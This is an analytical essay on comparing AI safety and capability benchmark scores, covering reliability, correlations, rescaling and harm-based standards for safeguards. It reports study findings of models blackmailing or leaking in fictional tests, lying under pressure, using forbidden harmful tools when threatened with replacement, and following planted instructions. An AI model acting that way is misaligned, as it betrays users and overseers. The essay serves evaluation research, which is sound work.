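The gap between a model's safety and capability scores can be unreliable even when both tests are good, because subtracting one score from the other removes most of what they share but keeps the errors in both. When the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, about the level for ETHICS and TruthfulQA, half of the variation in this gap across models is noise.

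Long benchmarks suffer less from this. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the audit of agent-safety benchmarks from July 2026, estimated reliability by splitting each test in half and comparing the results. It found a reliability of 0.96 for both MMLU and the F1 score on R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe agent records. The two scores correlated at 0.76, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.83 for the gap between them. But the researchers ran each model only once, so these estimates cover noise from the choice of items and not variation between runs. If including that variation lowered both tests' reliabilities to 0.9, the gap's reliability would drop to 0.58.

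### When more capability means a lower safety score

A strong negative correlation between safety and capability scores makes the gap between them very reliable but not useful, because the gap then measures capability. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safe, so its safety scores correlate negatively with capability by construction. The correlations were −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity, which mainly confirms that models with more general knowledge also know more about these subjects. If a model's general and hazardous knowledge both rise from 60% to 80%, its safety score falls from 40 to 20 and the gap grows from 20 points to 60.

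For standardized scores, a short calculation shows how far any gap follows capability. If *r* is the correlation between safety and capability, the correlation between the gap and capability is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

At *r* = −0.88, the correlation between the gap and the capability score is 0.97, so the gap ranks models almost exactly as the capability test does. Even if safety and capability are unrelated and *r* is 0, the correlation is 0.71. We should therefore expect more capable models to have larger gaps even when the scores are unrelated, so a chart showing this pattern is weak evidence that capability makes models less safe.

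Ren and colleagues don't regard the negative correlation as a fault in WMDP. Making a model smarter doesn't raise its WMDP safety score, so the benchmark is hard to use for safetywashing and is a good test of methods for removing dangerous knowledge. A reader of their post pointed out that the correlation might turn positive if developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their best models.

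The negative correlation for sycophancy is more informative, because the scoring rule doesn't force capable models to agree with the user. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports a similar pattern for honesty. MASK measures a model's beliefs separately from its statements under pressure, so ignorance doesn't count as lying. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more factually accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

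This is a good reason for concern, and it doesn't depend on subtracting one score from another. The pattern isn't inevitable, though. *The MASK Benchmark* attributes high honesty scores partly to developers' design decisions and fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues thought the correlation for sycophancy would probably rise as models improved, because TruthfulQA scores had also once followed model scale less closely.

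### Two scores can rise together and still be different

A high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same thing. One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that more capable models usually came out later, when developers knew more about safety training. Safety and capability would then rise together even if they were distinct and had separate causes. One of the researchers accepted that the correlations don't show an intrinsic or causal link, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding which safety problems will persist as models grow.

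Safety scores can correlate strongly with capability and still reflect some real differences in safety. At a correlation of 0.8, differences in capability account for 64% of the variation in safety ranks, and some of the remaining 36% may be real safety. Measurement error makes that remainder look larger than it is, because it lowers the observed correlation. If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.8 would correspond to a true one of 0.89, leaving only about 21% of the variation unexplained by capability.

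Comparing models with similar capability is more informative. *Safety, or Just Capability?* put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and measured how often they avoided doing so. o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19, even though the three had nearly the same combined score on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, so this test measures something that the knowledge tests miss. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also reports that safety fine-tuning made agents much less vulnerable than gains in general capability alone would predict.

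A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that scored models by rolling dice would have a correlation of about zero.

Their results for 2024 benchmarks have held up in part. Using newer models, Desai and colleagues found that ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The correlation with capability is negative for privacy and unsafe behavior.

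### Safety that depends on skill

Some kinds of safety may require competence. A chatbot can kill a patient by confusing milligrams with micrograms or missing a drug interaction. A benchmark of safe prescribing should correlate with medical ability, because a model has to recognize such errors to avoid them. That correlation seems a poor reason to reject the benchmark.

Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. Their argument is about where to spend effort. If a safety problem shrinks as models improve, developers who are already racing to improve their models will reduce it anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away by themselves. They make three recommendations:

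- People who publish a new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability.
- Benchmark makers should look for measures that separate safety from capability, as the calibration error does and the Brier score doesn't.
- Developers shouldn't say that a model is safer unless its safety has improved by more than its general progress would explain.

This argument works only if the benchmark captures the safety problem. Ren and colleagues concede in a footnote to their post that a benchmark that correlates highly with capability may miss ways the safety property could diverge from capability. For example, newer models may score higher at recognizing cruelty without being any less likely to act cruelly. Ren and colleagues also exclude "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some threshold, and focus on benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise.

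A hospital can use a safe-prescribing benchmark to choose a model, however strongly scores on it correlate with capability scores. But the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure a lack of safety separate from capability. If a model scores 90 on a medical exam and 70 on safe prescribing, it lacks a particular medical skill, and more medical training may fix that.

### Adding models changes the answer

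A capabilities correlation is calculated across a group of models, so it can change when the group changes. A critic commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* noted that someone could deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with extra safety training. The researcher who replied agreed that the results depend on both the models and the capability benchmarks, and thought the method works best among models trained with similar techniques.

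*Safety, or Just Capability?* shows how much a correlation can change when more models are tested. One of its scores is the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognizes as harmless. This score had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20 models. A researcher who stopped at nine would have concluded that the score measures capability rather than safety.

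The correlation of 0.85 comes from only nine models and has a rough 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.97, while the interval for 0.16 with 20 models is −0.30 to 0.56. The intervals overlap slightly, so chance could explain much of the fall. Individual models also affect the correlation a lot. For example, Mistral-Nemo has the lowest GPQA score of the 18 models that completed three of the audit's safety benchmarks, but the fifth-highest share of harmless records recognized.

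The scoring rule matters as much as the sample. These four scores come from the same R-Judge verdicts by the same 20 models.

| Score | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 |
| Unsafe records caught | 0.40 |
| Harmless records recognized | 0.16 |

By Ren and colleagues' standards, R-Judge would be prone to safetywashing with the first two scores and fairly safe from it with the last.

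The audit's blackmail and leaking test gave a less clear result. Among 21 models, avoiding these actions had a correlation of −0.44 with the combined knowledge score, which suggests that more knowledgeable models behave worse. After the researchers added 19 newer models, the correlation was −0.16 among all 40 and 0.07 among the new models alone. However, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to 0.78, which includes zero, so the data don't establish that the relationship weakened. They also don't establish that a relationship existed, since the intervals for both −0.44 and −0.16 include zero. Over a similar expansion, from 21 models to 41, the correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks went from 0.08 to 0.34, and the interval for that change includes zero as well.

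Splitting the models by developer shows why the choice of sample matters so much.

| Developer | Knowledge and resisting jailbreaks | Knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 | 0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 0.64 | 0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

The more knowledgeable models tended to be safer on both tests within Anthropic's and OpenAI's ranges, but less safe within Meta's, Google's and Mistral's. No single row deserves much weight, because a random ordering of four models has a 1 in 24 chance of giving a correlation of exactly −1. But the table gives reason not to assume a single relationship between safety and capability, since the relationship may depend on what each developer does in training.

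Even with a fixed set of models, whether a model seems to lag can depend on which safety benchmark is used. The audit ranked the same 18 models on three safety benchmarks. Here are the ranks of four of the models, with their GPQA ranks for comparison.

| Model | GPQA | Recognizing harmless records (R-Judge) | Resisting planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
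|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15 | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 18 | 5 | 16 | 15 |

GPT-4.1-nano's safety rank is six places above its knowledge rank on InjecAgent and six places below it on AgentHarm. Llama 3.1 8B is near the bottom of every list except AgentHarm, where it comes first, perhaps partly because it is too weak to finish the harmful tasks.

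AgentHarm measures more than inability, though. After allowing for knowledge, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks in a separate chat test that doesn't require tools. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the correlation suggests that both tests measure a tendency to refuse that the knowledge tests don't.

### A test designed to leave ability out

Another approach is to build a safety test that hardly depends on ability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful, that could each complete it. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The tools are simulated, so a model only has to choose between them and doesn't need to know how to break into a computer or make a toxin.

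The safe tool always returns an error, and the model is told it can't fix the error. Up to 12 messages then put increasing pressure on the model, for instance through a closer deadline or a threat to replace it. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point. Across 12 models, the average was 19% without pressure and 47% with it. At the highest pressure, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate, 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 79.0%. The much smaller Qwen 3 8B had nearly the same rate as Gemini, 75.2%.

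Sehwag and colleagues compared these results with the models' ratings on LMArena, which come from users' votes, and found a correlation of about 0.10. They conclude that general capability and this kind of safety are largely separate. They compare the ratings with misbehavior in their chart but with safety in their text, so it isn't clear whether the better-rated models did slightly worse or slightly better. The correlation is close to zero in either case, but with only 12 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

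Ren and colleagues included Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) among their safety benchmarks as a test of alignment with human preferences, and found that its scores mostly followed capability. A year later, Sehwag and colleagues used it as their measure of capability.

The fifth premise is more plausible for PropensityBench than for TruthfulQA, but a low correlation with capability doesn't make a score stable. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios without pressure, the third-lowest rate of the 12 models, and in 77.8% under the highest pressure, the second-highest rate. Its safety score would fall from about 96 to 22, and a gap calculated from that score would grow by 74 points with no change in the model's capability.

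## What balance between safety and capability could mean

The sixth premise, that balance requires equal scores, could be false even if safety and capability had a common unit. The temperatures of a refrigerator and an oven are both measured in degrees, but a kitchen works well with one at 4 and the other at 200.

People who call for balance rarely say what would count as achieving it. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson promised to keep innovating on safety and governance "at pace with capabilities" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Such a promise could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

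| Meaning of balance | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Equal scores | Both properties measured in one unit, and a reason why the amounts should match |
| Equal rates of improvement | Measurements at two dates, on scales where gains are comparable, and a reason why the gains should match |
| Safeguards sufficient for the harm a model could do | An estimate of that harm with the safeguards in place, and a limit on how much is acceptable |
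| Comparable effort | Figures for the money, staff and computing power that go into each |

### A diagonal that moves with the axes

A 45-degree line on a chart marks equal scores only if one point of score takes up the same length on both axes. If both axes run from 0 to 100 and are 10 centimeters long, a model that scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety is below the line. If a designer stretches the safety axis to 20 centimeters, the 45-degree line passes through a capability of 80 and a safety of 40, so the same model is now well above it.

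Even if the line on the chart were based on the scores rather than the paper, the scores would still depend on the choice of test. If a harder set of exam questions lowered a model's capability score from 80 to 60, the model would move from "unsafe" to "balanced" without changing. GPT-4o likewise crossed the line when its safety score came from a different published measure.

Equal rates of improvement have the same problem. Here are two versions of an invented model.

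| | Old version | New version | Gain in points | Percentage growth | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50% | 33% |
| Safety | 20 | 35 | 15 | 75% | 19% |

Capability improved faster in points and in the reduction of failures, while safety improved faster in percentage growth. Multiplying every safety score by 4/3 would make both gains 20 points.

If the scores only rank the versions of a model, rescaling a chart's axes can hide almost any difference in how fast safety and capability improve. Suppose three versions score 50, 70 and 90 for capability and 10, 12 and 15 for safety. Changing the safety scores to 50, 70 and 90 keeps their order and puts all three versions on the diagonal. If the third version's safety score were 8 instead, no rescaling that keeps the order could do this, because the most capable version would still have the lowest safety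 score. Rescaling can therefore change the slope of the line but not whether safety rises or falls as capability grows.

Comparing percentage growth partly solves the problem, because it requires a true zero on each scale but no common unit. Economists compare a country's population growth with its output growth this way. If the length of task a model can complete and the time an attacker needs to break its safeguards both doubled in a year, both grew by 100%, whether measured in hours or minutes. But equal growth in safety might be far too little, because a model that can handle tasks twice as long might be able to do ten times as much harm.

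### The AI-45° Law as a guiding principle

Yang and colleagues call their law a guiding principle and allow flexibility within "a defined range", but the axes have no numbers, so nobody can say how wide that range is.

The fairest reading of the diagonal is that developers should improve safety along with capability and not wait for something to go wrong. The yellow line makes this more concrete. Yang and colleagues present it as an extension of company policies such as Anthropic's, and want more rigorous assurance and safety protocols for systems that pass the warning threshold.

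This much makes sense without numbers, and a developer can violate it by releasing a more capable model with weaker protections than its predecessor, or by giving only basic tests to a model that has passed a warning threshold. The claims that safety is improving at the wrong rate, or that current AI is far below the line, don't make sense without numbers. Neither does Wang and colleagues' objection to development above the line, since a different safety scale could put the same models below it.

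A laboratory could give the diagonal a real meaning by rating its safeguards by the most capable model they would keep acceptably safe. Engineers rate bridges in a similar way. If a truck weighs 25 tons and a bridge can carry 20, the truck is 5 tons too heavy, and the subtraction makes sense because engineers have worked out the bridge's strength in tons of traffic. With safeguards rated this way, a model on the diagonal would have just enough protection, and one above it would have a safety margin rather than an imbalance. But to work out the rating, the laboratory would need to know who might misuse the model, how often they would succeed and what damage they would do, and subtracting benchmark scores takes none of this into account.

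### Enough safety for the harm a model could do

A simple way to estimate the harm from misuse is to multiply three numbers:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times f \times H$$

*N* is the number of attempts at misuse in a year, *f* is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, and *H* is the average harm per success, counting successes that lead to nothing as zero. If *T* is the most harm people will accept in a year, the model must refuse at least this share of attempts:

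$$\text{required refusal rate} = 1 - \frac{T}{N \times H}$$

The required rate rises with *H*, and *H* tends to rise with capability, because a more capable model gives a criminal better help. The next table assumes 100,000 attempts a year and a limit of $1 million. The models and amounts are invented.

| What the model can help with | Average harm per failure | Yearly harm at 99% refusal | Required refusal rate |
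|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy scam emails | $100 | $100,000 | 90% |
| Break-ins at small firms | $1,000 | $1 million | 99% |
| Attacks on hospitals and power grids | $1 million | $1 billion | 99.999% |

A 99% refusal rate is more than enough for the weakest model and just enough for the middle one, but it allows 1,000 times the acceptable harm for the strongest model.

The diagonal is the wrong standard for both the weakest and the strongest model. If the weakest model scores 40 for both capability and safety, it is "balanced", but it complies with 60% of harmful requests and causes $6 million of harm, six times the limit. If the strongest model scores 90 for capability and 99 for safety, its safety score is higher than its capability score, but it is by far the most dangerous of the three. The required refusal rate rises by less than one point between the middle model and the strongest, so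 the line of sufficient safety would be almost flat there on an ordinary chart.

How safe a model needs to be also depends on how the developer releases it. If only vetted organizations could use the strongest model, there might be 50 attempts at misuse a year instead of 100,000. A refusal rate of 99% would then lead to $500,000 of expected harm, which is within the limit. If the developer instead published the model's weights, users could train the refusals away and *f* could approach 1, even though the model's benchmark scores would be the same as under restricted access.

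This arithmetic doesn't reflect that a second copy of the same dangerous recipe may add little harm, or that a determined attacker will keep trying after a refusal. An average also treats a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster the same as a certain loss of $1 million, although many people would much rather accept the certain loss. Regulators sometimes limit the chance of a catastrophe for this reason. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the American aviation standard, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

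### Measuring safeguards in an attacker's time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that an AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of risk. To account for persistent attackers, the developer hires a red team to try to get round the safeguards and records how long the team takes to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests. If the safeguards include banning accounts, the developer adds the time an attacker would lose to each ban.

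Experts then estimate how likely a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, is to cause large-scale harm after a given amount of work. They also estimate how much an assistant without safeguards would speed up that work and how long novices are willing to keep trying. The developer adds the delay from the safeguards and calculates how much the assistant with safeguards increases expected harm compared with having no assistant.

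For example, suppose a plot would take a novice 24 months unaided and 6 months with an AI assistant that has no safeguards. If safeguards add 3 months, the assistant still saves the novice 15 months. If they add 20 months, the plot takes 26 months, which is longer than it would take unaided. We can subtract the effect of safety from the effect of capability here because both are measured in months of the same person's time on the same project, and a benchmark percentage can't replace either figure.

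Such estimates are partly guesswork, because nobody knows how many people would spend two years on a plot, or the average harm when a model helps with an attack. But a rough estimate can still be enough to make a decision. If the average harm per failure for the strongest model in the table is between $10,000 and $1 million, the required refusal rate is between 99.9% and 99.999%, so 99% is too low across the whole range. Comparing two benchmark scores requires no such guesses, but only because the gap between them leaves out harm.

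### Capability thresholds and required safeguards

AI companies' safety policies mostly use the idea of sufficient safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies, nine of which set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself.

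OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, pairs capability thresholds with required safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before it releases the model. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. A model below both thresholds doesn't trigger these requirements, whatever its refusal score.

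In Campos and colleagues' more formal account, choosing any two of the acceptable risk, the capability threshold and the required strength of the safeguards determines the third, just as *T* and *H* determine the refusal rate in the formula above when the number of attempts is fixed. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench must have "security level 3", a standard of protection against theft, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The security level isn't a percentage, and the method doesn't involve subtracting it from the Cybench score.

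Campos and colleagues say that if the developer can't reach the required standard, it must stop development until it can. They add that few protections exist against the most serious risks, so in practice developers may have to limit capability instead.

Real policies are much vaguer than this example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 policies on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it will tolerate, often because its policy used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a measurable limit on risk, nobody outside the company can work out which safeguards a capability threshold requires.

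Those scores depend on a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from Campos and colleagues' framework, and several people worked on both papers. They assessed written commitments rather than companies' actions, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. Still, a company that combined the best commitments of all 12 companies would score 51%, so the low scores aren't only due to criteria that are impossible to meet.

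### Comparable effort

Balance could also mean that developers put comparable effort into safety and capability. Spending on both can be measured in dollars, so comparing them requires no measurement theory. If a company spends $900 million on making models more capable and $100 million on making them safer, it spends nine times as much on capability, a difference of $800 million.

Spending is hard to classify as safety or capability. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both more useful and easier to control, and a company that wants to look responsible could count the whole cost as safety spending. Outsiders usually can't check the figures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, can't assess how much they invest in protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

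Effort is also a poor measure of results. A $20 million filter might stop nearly all misuse of one model, and another model might still be unsafe after $1 billion of safety work. Safety and capability budgets don't have to be equal, just as a city doesn't have to spend as much on its fire department as on housing. Spending figures are better evidence of a company's priorities than of whether its models are safe enough, and readers can't infer either budget from benchmark scores.

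### Whether companies are keeping pace

The latest edition of the Index, published in July 2026, concludes that companies "have not kept pace" with advancing capabilities. The Future of Life Institute did not base this conclusion on a gap between two scores, although the wording sounds as if it did.

Seven experts gave nine companies letter grades against absolute standards, based on evidence covering 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Only four of the indicators are safety benchmarks or sets of them, including HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's tests. All four are in one area, and the overall grade averages the six areas, so benchmarks could determine at most a sixth of it. The Institute used capability rankings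 to help choose which companies to include, but the rankings didn't count toward the grades.

A company's grade can therefore get worse even as its benchmark gap narrows. A developer could raise its safety score from 70 to 95 while abandoning a promise to pause dangerous work. Its gap would shrink, but the experts might well lower its grade. Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results were stronger than the panel expected, but the company still got a D− overall and an F for risk assessment, and it has published no safety framework.

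The Institute's case rests largely on what models can do and what companies have promised. On capability, it cites Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. On safety, it reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies have backed away from commitments to release systems only with safety measures appropriate to their capabilities. Readers can check part of this complaint about sufficient safeguards by comparing successive versions of the companies' policies.

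Some evidence points the other way. Five of the companies have published and updated fuller safety frameworks. The Institute itself says that developers judged some recent systems too consequential to release without robust restrictions, which is roughly the kind of judgment a capability threshold is meant to prompt.

Changes in the grades are weaker evidence than the broken pledges. Of the eight companies in both this edition and the previous one, four got lower grades, one got a higher grade and three stayed the same. But the Institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the panel had a new member, so these changes may explain part of the decline. On the other hand, a company whose grade stays the same could be falling behind if its newer models need stronger protection.

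The grades also reflect what companies disclose and, to a small extent, whether they share the Institute's views. The Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company might reject that policy and still protect its current models well. To rebut the Institute's conclusion, though, it would need to show that its safeguards keep the risk from those models below a stated limit, and a smaller gap between its HELM Safety and MMLU scores wouldn't show that.

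## Comparisons that can be defended

People can still compare models without subtracting safety scores from capability scores. Someone choosing between two chatbots, or checking whether a new version is safer than the last, can use comparisons that need fewer of the six premises. Most of these compare one safety score with another, or a model with an altered copy of itself.

### One safety test, held fixed

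The simplest comparison is between two models' scores on the same safety benchmark, with the same items, judge and attack effort. For example, if a new version refused 84% of 400 requests and the old one refused 80% of the same requests, we can compare those rates without any capability score. Concluding that the new version is safer also requires assuming that the requests represent the harm in question and that neither score has reached the benchmark's ceiling.

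Keeping the items fixed makes the comparison more precise too. Suppose the new version refuses 20 requests that the old one accepted, and accepts 4 that the old one refused. If *b* and *c* are these two counts and *n* is the number of requests, the difference between the scores and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

The difference is 4 points with a standard error of 1.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 6.4. If the testers had given each version its own set of 400 requests and got the same two scores, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points. The interval would then run from −1.3 to 9.3, so the new version might be no safer.

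It is less obvious how much of the test to hold fixed. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an AI testing network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. It allows more freedom with prompts, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model can do. The guidance doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, but similar reasoning applies to them. An attack written for one model may fail on another just because it doesn't suit that model, so giving attackers the same time and budget for each model can be fairer than reusing the same attack.

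Models may also fail to give usable answers to some items. *Safety, or Just Capability?* ran 300 items from InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent follows instructions planted in what it reads, and calculated how much the unusable replies could affect the results.

| Model | Usable replies | Attacks resisted, usable replies only | Counting unusable replies as failures | Counting unusable replies as safe |
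|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 116 | 32% | 12% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 194 | 60% | 39% | 74% |
| o3-mini | 300 | 87% | 87% | 87% |

o3-mini beats the other two however one counts. The order of Llama and Qwen is uncertain, because their possible scores overlap.

The main drawback of a fixed test is that it ages, because newer models may have seen its items in training.

### Ranks and clean wins

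A model's rank or percentile among named models can be compared across safety and capability tests without a common unit. In the same audit's table of 18 models, o3-mini ranks first on the science test GPQA, first at recognizing harmless agent records, fourth at not completing harmful tasks and sixth at resisting planted instructions. A buyer can use these ranks to see where o3-mini is strong compared with the other 17 models, provided that the tests separate the models reliably.

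A model's rank can change when other models are added or removed, or because of small differences between test items. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the items, a model in the top quarter on AgentHarm, which had 44 harmful tasks, stayed there 79% of the time. On their jailbreak test, the figure was 96%.

If one model scores higher than another on every measure, it ranks higher however the measures are weighted. o3-mini leads Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way on all four measures above. GPT-4o resists planted instructions slightly better than o3-mini (0.90 against 0.87) but scores lower on the other three measures, so a buyer choosing between them has to decide how much that resistance matters. A lead on every measure also depends on which measures are included. If balanced accuracy replaced the share of harmless records recognized, Gemini would lead o3-mini on that measure, 0.78 to 0.76.

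### Safer than other models of the same ability

Where safety scores rise with capability, regression can remove the part of the rise that greater ability would explain. Researchers fit a line through the scores of many models and look at how far each model is from it:

$$\text{residual} = S - (\alpha + \beta C)$$

*S* is the model's safety score, *C* is its capability score, and *α* and *β* are the line's intercept and slope. A positive residual means the model scores higher on safety than the line predicts from its capability score.

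For example, across the 18 models in the audit's published table, the best-fitting line for balanced accuracy on R-Judge's agent records is about 47.7 + 0.436 × GPQA, with both scores in percent.

| Model | GPQA | R-Judge balanced accuracy | Expected from GPQA | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 76 | 81 | −5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1 | 85 | 73 | +12 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3 | 59 | 70 | −11 |
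| Mixtral 8x22B | 33.2 | 70 | 62 | +8 |

DeepSeek-V3 scores much higher on R-Judge than its science score would predict. o3-mini scores 5 points lower than predicted, which is unremarkable because models typically fall about 8 points above or below the prediction.

Safety and capability scores don't have to share a unit for residuals to be calculated. If someone doubles every safety score and adds 30, every residual doubles and keeps its sign. Doing the same to the capability scores changes the slope of the line but not the residuals. A rescaling that stretches one part of a scale more than another could still change the residuals, which is one reason to use ranks instead of scores, as the audit does.

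The audit's researchers used this method to estimate how much safety varies between developers. After they adjusted for ability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models rank at avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers don't conclude that the developers' choices caused these differences, partly because their capability measure covers only knowledge tests and may miss skill at acting as an agent.

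A model with a good residual can still be unsafe. Mixtral has a better residual than o3-mini but is less accurate at spotting unsafe records (70 versus 76), and a company that needs a reliable monitor should care about accuracy. Residuals, like z-scores, average zero in any group, so they can't show whether the whole group is dangerous.

Noise in the capability scores causes a less obvious error by flattening the fitted line. If the capability test has a reliability of 0.8, the slope will be about 80% of its true value. Suppose safety really rises by half a point for each point of capability. A model 20 points above average in capability should then be 10 points above average in safety, but the fitted line predicts only 8, so the other 2 points look like extra safety.

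The result also depends on what else the researchers adjust for. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and compared their MMLU accuracy with the share of attacks that succeeded. Across the 100 model-language combinations, the correlation was −0.47, so higher accuracy went with fewer successful attacks. After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. Adjusting for MMLU alone would therefore have treated differences in attack success as effects of ability when they may have had other causes.

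Adjusting a safety score for capability makes little difference when the two are barely correlated. Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation on PropensityBench, so the raw scores are enough to show that Claude 4 Sonnet used forbidden tools much less than most of the models that users rated above it.

### Months between two milestones

Another way to avoid the problem of units is to measure the gap between models in months, which are easier to understand than index points. Epoch AI reports that in early 2026 the best models with downloadable weights were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index.

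The economist Pavle Sicherl developed a general version of this measure, called S-time-distance. *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures* (Sicherl, 2011) explains that it compares the dates when two series reach the same level, instead of their levels on the same date. *S-Time-Distance* (2018) applies it to men's and women's life expectancy, and recommends time as a unit that people can compare across different subjects.

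Applied to safety and capability, the lag would be

$$\text{lag} = t_S(s) - t_C(c)$$

where *t*_C(*c*) is the date on which a model first reached capability level *c*, and *t*_S(*s*) is the date on which one first reached safety level *s*. Here is an invented history of two tests.

| Level | First reached on the capability test | First reached on the safety test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | January 2025 | April 2025 |
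| 70% | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| 80% | December 2025 | October 2026 |

Reporting a score on a different scale doesn't change any of these dates. If the testers reported 80% resistance to attack as "five attempts on average", a model would still have first reached that level in October 2026.

However, the result depends heavily on which levels we compare. Safety is 3 months behind if we compare the dates when each score reached 60%, and 10 months behind if we use 80%. If we pair 80% for capability with 60% for safety, safety reached its level 8 months before capability did. Sicherl's life expectancy example doesn't have this problem because 75 years means the same for men and women, whereas we have no basis for treating 80% on a coding test as equivalent to 80% on a refusal test.

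One solution is to calculate separate lags for safety and capability. If developer B reached 80% on the capability test 4 months after developer A, and 80% on the safety test 11 months after A, then B is further behind on safety. Each lag uses a single test, so there is no need to match safety scores to capability scores. The lags can still vary with the score level and the period. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months.

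Another solution is to choose the levels for a practical reason. A regulator could ask when a model was first able to help a novice make a known weapon, and when a model with that ability first had safeguards that would stop the novice. The public would have been exposed to that risk in the months between the two dates. The second date must come from a model that has both the ability and the safeguards, since otherwise it could come from a weak model that refuses everything.

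### One model with and without its safeguards

Testing one model under two conditions avoids many of the differences between models. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, calculates a "Resilience Gap" by subtracting a system's share of acceptable replies under attack from its share under ordinary conditions, using the same evaluators for both. A system that gives acceptable replies to 95% of requests normally and 75% under attack has a gap of 20 points. A system that goes from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5 points but is worse in both conditions, so readers need the original rates too.

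Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, use the same idea for models with downloadable weights, whose safeguards users can remove. They multiply what a model knows by how often it helps:

$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

The paper defines effective dangerous capability (*E*) as accuracy multiplied by compliance. Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions a model gets right, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers. The "safety gap" is the rise in *E* after someone removes the model's safeguards, which is quite different from capability minus safety.

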